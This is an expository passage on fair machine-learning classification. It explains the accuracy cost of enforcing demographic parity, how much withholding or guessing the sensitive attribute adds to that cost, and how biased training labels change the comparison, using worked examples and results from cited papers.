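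## How much accuracy parity costs, and how much a missing attribute adds

When base rates differ, even a classifier that predicts every label correctly violates parity, so it has to make mistakes to satisfy it. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, prove a lower limit on how many. Let b₀ and b₁ be the two groups' base rates, q₀ and q₁ their acceptance rates, and e₀ and e₁ the shares of each group that the classifier gets wrong. If 30% of a group have the favourable label and the classifier accepts 22%, it must be wrong about at least 8% of the group. In general,

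|b₀ − q₀| ≤ e₀ and |b₁ − q₁| ≤ e₁.

By the triangle inequality, the direct distance from b₀ to b₁ is no longer than a route through q₀ and q₁:

|b₀ − b₁| ≤ |b₀ − q₀| + |q₀ − q₁| + |q₁ − b₁| ≤ e₀ + (parity gap) + e₁.

Under parity the middle term is zero, so the two error rates add up to at least the difference in base rates.

If two groups have base rates of 30% and 10%, their error rates under parity add up to at least 20 points, so at least one group has an error rate of 10% or more. Allowing acceptance rates to differ by 5 points lowers the minimum total to 15 points, and allowing a 20-point difference lowers it to zero. A bank with perfect foresight achieves the 20-point minimum at any common acceptance rate between 10% and 30%. At 25%, for example, it misclassifies 5% of the first group and 15% of the second.

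The floor counts both groups equally, but overall accuracy gives more weight to the larger one. The solution that loses the least overall accuracy therefore puts all the mistakes in the smaller group, as in the earlier example of a bank that was 98% accurate while wrongly accepting a fifth of the minority.

If the bank knows S when it decides, parity need not raise the overall error rate by more than the original gap multiplied by the smaller group's share of the population. The bank can close a 20-point gap by changing its decision for 20% of the smaller group, and each change adds at most one mistake. For a perfect classifier, this ceiling equals the lowest overall error rate that the floor allows.

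Zhao and Gordon extend the lower bound on error to a network's internal representations, where removing more information about the sensitive attribute S raises the bound. Zhao, Coston and colleagues show in *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) that the bound disappears if the representation only has to be independent of S among people with the same label, which gives separation instead of parity.

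The floor is a minimum for total errors, so it doesn't measure how many errors parity adds. Zhao and Gordon trained a network on the Adult census data together with a critic built to predict sex from the network's last hidden layer. The base rates were 31.0% for men and 11.3% for women, so the floor was 19.7 points.

| Weight on the critic | Overall error | Sum of the groups' error rates | Parity gap |
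|---|---|---|---|
| No critic | 15.7% | 27.5 points | 18.9 points |
| 1 | 16.2% | 28.6 points | 11.3 points |
| 5 | 16.6% | 29.5 points | 3.2 points |
| 50 | 20.1% | 36.0 points | 2.8 points |

The ordinary network was already well above the theorem's lower bound, so the theorem doesn't rule out reaching parity with no further loss of accuracy. In practice, closing most of the gap reduced accuracy by 0.9 points. A penalty ten times stronger reduced accuracy by another 3.5 points and narrowed the gap by only 0.4.

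Parity can also reduce accuracy when the floor is zero. In an example from *Metrizing Fairness* (Rychener, Taşkesen and Kuhn, 2022), both groups have a base rate of 50%, and 20% of each group has a certain feature. In group 1, the label is favourable for 90% of people with the feature and 40% of those without it. In group 0, the figures are 30% and 55%. The most accurate classifier accepts the 20% of group 1 who have the feature and the 80% of group 0 who don't. If the groups are equally large, it is right 62% of the time, compared with 59% for the best classifier with equal acceptance rates.

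### Alignment between the label and the attribute

The actual loss in accuracy depends on which decisions have to change. In the best group-blind rule, reversing the decision about a person with features x lowers accuracy by |2P(Y=1|x) − 1| and changes the gap by |D(x)|. Reversals lose the least accuracy for a given change in the gap when the person's label is uncertain but their group is fairly clear.

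In the earlier example with four equally common types of applicant, the ordinary rule accepted types 1 and 2 and had a gap of 50 points. Accepting type 3 as well, whose members repay 45% of the time, narrows the gap by 30 points and lowers accuracy by 2.5 points. Refusing type 2, whose members repay 60% of the time, closes the remaining 20 points and lowers accuracy by another 5. The accuracy lost per point of gap closed rises from 0.08 to 0.25 points, because it makes sense to start with the changes that lose the least accuracy for each point. This is one reason why closing the last few points of a gap reduces accuracy so much.

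Menon and Williamson (2018) related the accuracy lost under parity to how closely predicting the label Y aligns with predicting the group S. If the same features predict both, people whose group is clear tend to have a clear label too, and reversing decisions about them greatly reduces accuracy. If Y and S are identical, parity makes the two groups' error rates add up to 100%. If P(Y=1|x) has the same distribution in both groups, the most accurate group-blind classifier already satisfies parity, so no accuracy is lost.

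Kamishima and colleagues measured moderate losses of accuracy on real data when the classifier could use the sensitive attribute S. Separate thresholds for men and women nearly closed the gap and lowered the accuracy of logistic regression by 2.2 points on Adult and 4.1 on the Dutch census. The losses were 2.9 and 4.5 points when the overall acceptance rate also had to stay constant, as it would for a university with a fixed number of places.

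The measured effect of parity on accuracy also depends on the baseline classifier. On the Adult dataset, enforcing parity raised a naive Bayes classifier's accuracy from 82.0% to 83.7%. The original classifier had accepted 32% of people when only 23.5% had the favourable label, so adjusting its thresholds also corrected this over-acceptance, a fault unrelated to parity.

### Hiding the attribute at decision time

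With the same four types of applicants, a bank that knows S can equalize the two groups' acceptance rates with a smaller loss of accuracy. If S doesn't improve the prediction of repayment once the features are known, the best thresholds are 0.6 for group 1 and 0.4 for group 0. The bank accepts type 3 applicants only from group 0 and rejects two sevenths of the type 2 applicants in group 1, chosen at random. Both groups then have an acceptance rate of 65%. Accuracy falls by 3 points, compared with 7.5 under the group-blind rule, so not using S accounts for 4.5 points of that rule's loss.

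The difference can be far larger. Suppose a single yes-or-no test predicts repayment perfectly, the groups are equally large, and 55% of group 1 and 45% of group 0 pass. A bank that knows S can close the 10-point gap by refusing some of group 1's good payers, which leaves it 95% accurate. A group-blind bank sees only the test result. To equalise the groups' approval rates, it must give those who pass and those who fail the same chance of a loan, and its accuracy drops to 50%. It loses 5 points of accuracy for each point by which it narrows the gap, because the test result is only weakly related to group.

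Hou and Zhang (2024), in *Finite-Sample and Distribution-Free Fair Classification*, explain how high this price can go. Let α be the permitted gap and λ the price. Everyone whom the best rule accepts satisfies 2P(Y=1|x) − 1 ≥ λD(x), so averaging over the accepted people gives

λα = E[f λD] ≤ E[f (2P(Y=1|X) − 1)] ≤ 1.

The price is therefore at most 1/α, which is 20 for a permitted gap of 5 points and 100 for a gap of 1 point. For equality of opportunity, which requires equal acceptance rates only among people with the favourable label, they prove that the group-blind price can grow in proportion to 1/α.

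When the classifier knows S, the accuracy lost per point of parity gap closed, λ, can't exceed the smaller group's share of the population. A larger λ would push one group's threshold past 0 or 1, so the bank would accept everyone in the disadvantaged group or nobody in the favoured one. Since the smaller group's share is at most half, closing the gap by one point never lowers accuracy by more than half a point.

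Hou and Zhang show that sampling error in the measured gap and error in estimating D(x) both raise the classifier's error rate, and that the increase grows at least in proportion to λ. If the classifier takes S as an input, estimating D for parity requires only the groups' shares of the population. Otherwise, the developer has to predict S from all the features, which takes far more data.

They tested this in a simulation with five features and 1,000 records for each of two training stages, using equality of opportunity. The table compares the error rates of the best possible classifier and the one their method learned.

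| Permitted gap | S known: best possible | S known: learned | S hidden: best possible | S hidden: learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 15.5% | 17.0% | 21.7% | 25.3% |
| 14 points | 15.7% | 17.5% | 23.5% | 28.6% |
| 8 points | 16.1% | 18.3% | 26.3% | 31.2% |

Tightening the limit from 20 points to 8 raised the lowest possible error rate by 0.6 points when the classifier knew S and by 4.6 points when it didn't. The learned group-blind classifier had an error rate another 4.9 points higher at the tightest limit. Part of that extra error came from a safety margin, since the method is designed to stay within the limit in 95% of runs. Its gap averaged 4.3 points when 8 were allowed.

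On the Adult data, predicting without S had almost no effect on accuracy. The error rate was between 15.0% and 15.1% with and without S, for every permitted gap in equality of opportunity from 4 to 10 points. Adult is a favourable case because its other features reveal sex well. The limits were also mild, since the gap in equality of opportunity on Adult is usually about 10 points before any correction. The parity gap is larger, at about 17 points, so the result doesn't show that enforcing parity without S would have as little effect on accuracy.

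*Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (Generali Lince, Flamary and colleagues, 2026) compares the two settings for predicted numbers, such as grades. Suppose two groups are equally large, and two people with the same rank in their own groups have predicted grades of 60 and 40. Parity gives both 50, which moves each prediction by 10 and adds 100 to the squared error. Stopping at 55 and 45 closes half the gap and adds 25, so closing the second half adds three times as much error as closing the first.

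That compromise comes from a penalty on the squared distance between the groups' predictions. Another penalty, based on how many people receive different predictions, gives some pairs the same grade and leaves the others unchanged. When the classifier doesn't know S, the best solution under the squared-distance penalty moves a person's prediction less if their features reveal little about their group. Guessing each person's group and applying that group's correction generally doesn't produce parity.

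Their framework also covers a bank that has a noisy proxy for S when it decides. The bank adds the proxy to the features, and as the proxy improves, the solution approaches the one for known S. A proxy computed from features the classifier already uses changes nothing, so predicting S from income and debts wouldn't help a classifier that already uses both. Surnames could reduce the accuracy lost to parity if the classifier doesn't otherwise receive them.

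### Few or no attribute labels in training

In *Fairness Under Demographic Scarce Regime*, Kenfack, Ebrahimi Kahou and Aïvodji (2023) studied what happens when most training records lack S. They used a fifth of each dataset to train a network to predict S, and the rest to train group-blind classifiers. To measure the uncertainty of each prediction of S, they ran the network many times with random parts switched off, averaged the results, and checked how decisively the average favoured one group. One version of their method trains the fair classifier only on people whose group the network predicts confidently. Another keeps everyone but gives the confident cases more weight in the fairness constraint.

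The table gives the accuracy of logistic regression, then its parity gap in percentage points. S is race in COMPAS and sex in the other two datasets.

| Training | Adult | COMPAS | Celebrity photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 85.1%, 17.1 | 68.1%, 28.5 | 80.3%, 17.6 |
| True S | 82.9%, 0.5 | 63.4%, 3.2 | 78.2%, 0.8 |
| Predicted S | 82.9%, 0.9 | 63.4%, 4.9 | 80.0%, 0.8 |
| Predicted S, confident cases only | 83.0%, 0.7 | 67.6%, 8.5 | 79.3%, 0.3 |
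| Predicted S, weighted by confidence | 84.6%, 3.2 | 67.2%, 2.7 | 79.9%, 3.8 |
| DRO, without S | 82.3%, 18.4 | 67.2%, 28.2 | 79.6%, 14.2 |

Enforcing parity with the true S lowered accuracy by 2.1 to 4.7 points. Using predictions of S instead gave the same or better accuracy, with a parity gap at most 1.7 points larger. DRO, which minimises the loss on the worst-off part of the data, reduced accuracy and left most of the gap in place.

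Kenfack and colleagues emphasise that their method often beat training with the true S. It clearly did so on COMPAS, where weighting by confidence was 3.8 points more accurate with a slightly smaller gap. The standard method must have made poor use of the true labels. Knowing less about S is not itself an advantage, because a developer with every true label could hide most of them and run the same method. A possible reason, suggested by the best group-blind rule, is that reversing a decision closes more of the gap when the person's group is clear, and concentrating the constraint on confident cases may steer training towards those people.

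On Adult, they also cut the share of records with a known S from 20% to 3%, about 1,465 people. Accuracy fell slightly and the gaps stayed about as small. Sex is easy to predict in Adult, so this is weak evidence for datasets where the features reveal less about S. But when the features reveal less, a group-blind classifier's gap is also more limited. Its predictions can be used to guess S, and with two equal groups and a gap of g, the guesses would be right (1 + g)/2 of the time. If no predictor of S can do better than 55%, the gap can't exceed 10 points. In law school data where the network predicted sex with 55% accuracy, the unconstrained gap was only 1.4 points.

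Kenfack and colleagues also suggest dropping the constraint and training only on people whose group is hard to predict. One such classifier had a gap of 0.9 points on Adult, but its accuracy was 77%, barely better than predicting the negative outcome for everyone.

### Lost accuracy, wasted accuracy and hidden gaps

Comparisons like these mix up three losses. A developer gives up some accuracy for parity even with perfect knowledge of S. With a poor proxy, the developer may give up more accuracy than needed to reach the same true gap, because the constraint changes decisions that didn't need to change. The classifier may also still have a gap between the true groups when the guessed groups have equal rates.

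Kenfack and colleagues report results for a small neural network on the Adult dataset. Without a constraint, it had 85.3% accuracy and a gap of 18.3 points between the groups' rates of positive predictions. Enforcing parity with the true sensitive attribute, S, reduced the gap to 0.6 points and accuracy to 80.1%, a loss of 5.2 points. With predicted S, accuracy was 79.5% and the gap was 2.9 points. Using predicted S instead of true S therefore lowered accuracy by another 0.6 points and left a gap 2.3 points larger, and closing that gap would lower accuracy further. A developer without the true S could measure only the gap between the predicted groups. If that gap was also about 0.6 points, the developer would have reported it and missed the other 2.3.

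Constraining the wrong attribute is the worst case. If a method like FairWS infers age instead of sex, the model loses all the accuracy that parity by age requires, and the gap between the sexes may not change.

Even when the developer has S, a gap can go unnoticed if the reported figure is an average over several runs. In the group-blind simulation with a limit of 8 points, Hou and Zhang also tested the rule that Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban derived. Its gap averaged 9.7 points, but it exceeded 20 points in 5% of runs. A bank deploys one classifier, so the spread across runs matters as much as the average.

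### Accuracy against biased labels

All these accuracy losses are measured against the recorded labels, on the assumption that those labels are the right standard. If the labels reflect past discrimination, a classifier whose predictions differ from them may be correcting errors, in which case its lower measured accuracy isn't a loss.

The earlier synthetic test by Kamishima and colleagues illustrates this. The fair label depended on 18 random yes-or-no features, and the sensitive attribute depended on two others. The recorded label depended on all 20 and was the only label used in training. The table compares accuracy on both labels.

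| Classifier | Accuracy on recorded labels | Accuracy on hidden fair labels | Parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 96.5% | 89.1% | 18.3 points |
| Calders and Verwer's classifier | 90.8% | 93.2% | 1.4 points |
| Logistic regression | 98.4% | 89.4% | 18.9 points |
| Logistic regression, separate thresholds | 93.3% | 92.2% | 1.2 points |

Parity seems to lower accuracy by more than 5 points when predictions are scored against the recorded labels, but it raises accuracy by 3 or 4 points against the fair labels. Every fairness method in the test was more accurate on the fair labels than its ordinary counterpart, though Kamishima and colleagues built those labels to be independent of S, so a parity constraint imposed a property they already had. The test shows that parity can recover fair labels if they satisfy parity, but not whether real fair labels do.

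Rychener and colleagues make the same argument with a calculation. In both groups, half the people have a feature that raises their true chance of success from 30% to 70%. The records are accurate for group 1 but show a 40% success rate for group 0, with or without the feature. A classifier trained on the records accepts only people in group 1 who have the feature. Under parity, the best classifier accepts everyone who has it. Its error rate is higher than the first classifier's on the recorded labels (40% against 35%) but lower on the true ones (30% against 40%). A parity constraint can therefore improve accuracy on new data that reflect the true target, though Rychener and colleagues stress that it doesn't always.

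The argument holds only if people with the same features have the same true chance of success, whatever their group, and that chance has the same distribution in both groups. If real differences in income make one group less likely to repay, the true target also violates parity.

Whether parity improves accuracy also depends on how well the classifier can identify people who were wrongly given unfavourable labels. Suppose the recorded base rates are 30% and 10%, the first group's labels are right, and a further m% of the second group deserved a favourable label. A classifier that matches the records is wrong about m% of the second group. A parity classifier that accepts 30% of both groups has to accept another 20% of the second. If it accepts the mislabelled people first, it is wrong about (20 − m)% of that group, so parity improves accuracy once m exceeds 10, half the recorded difference.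 If it can't distinguish them from the others with unfavourable labels, most of its extra acceptances are mistakes, even when m is 20. In both demonstrations, the features identify the mislabelled people well.

A developer can find out which classifier is more accurate in a particular application by collecting better labels for the people on whom the ordinary classifier and the parity classifier disagree. A bank could lend to a random sample of them and record who repays. An employer could ask assessors to mark their work without knowing who did it. The parity classifier is more accurate if it is right about more than half of these people, and with a sample of 400 the standard error is at most 2.5 percentage points. In the example from Rychener and colleagues, the classifiers disagree about the members of group 0 who have the feature. Accepting them is right 40% of the time according to the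 recorded labels, but 70% of the time in reality.
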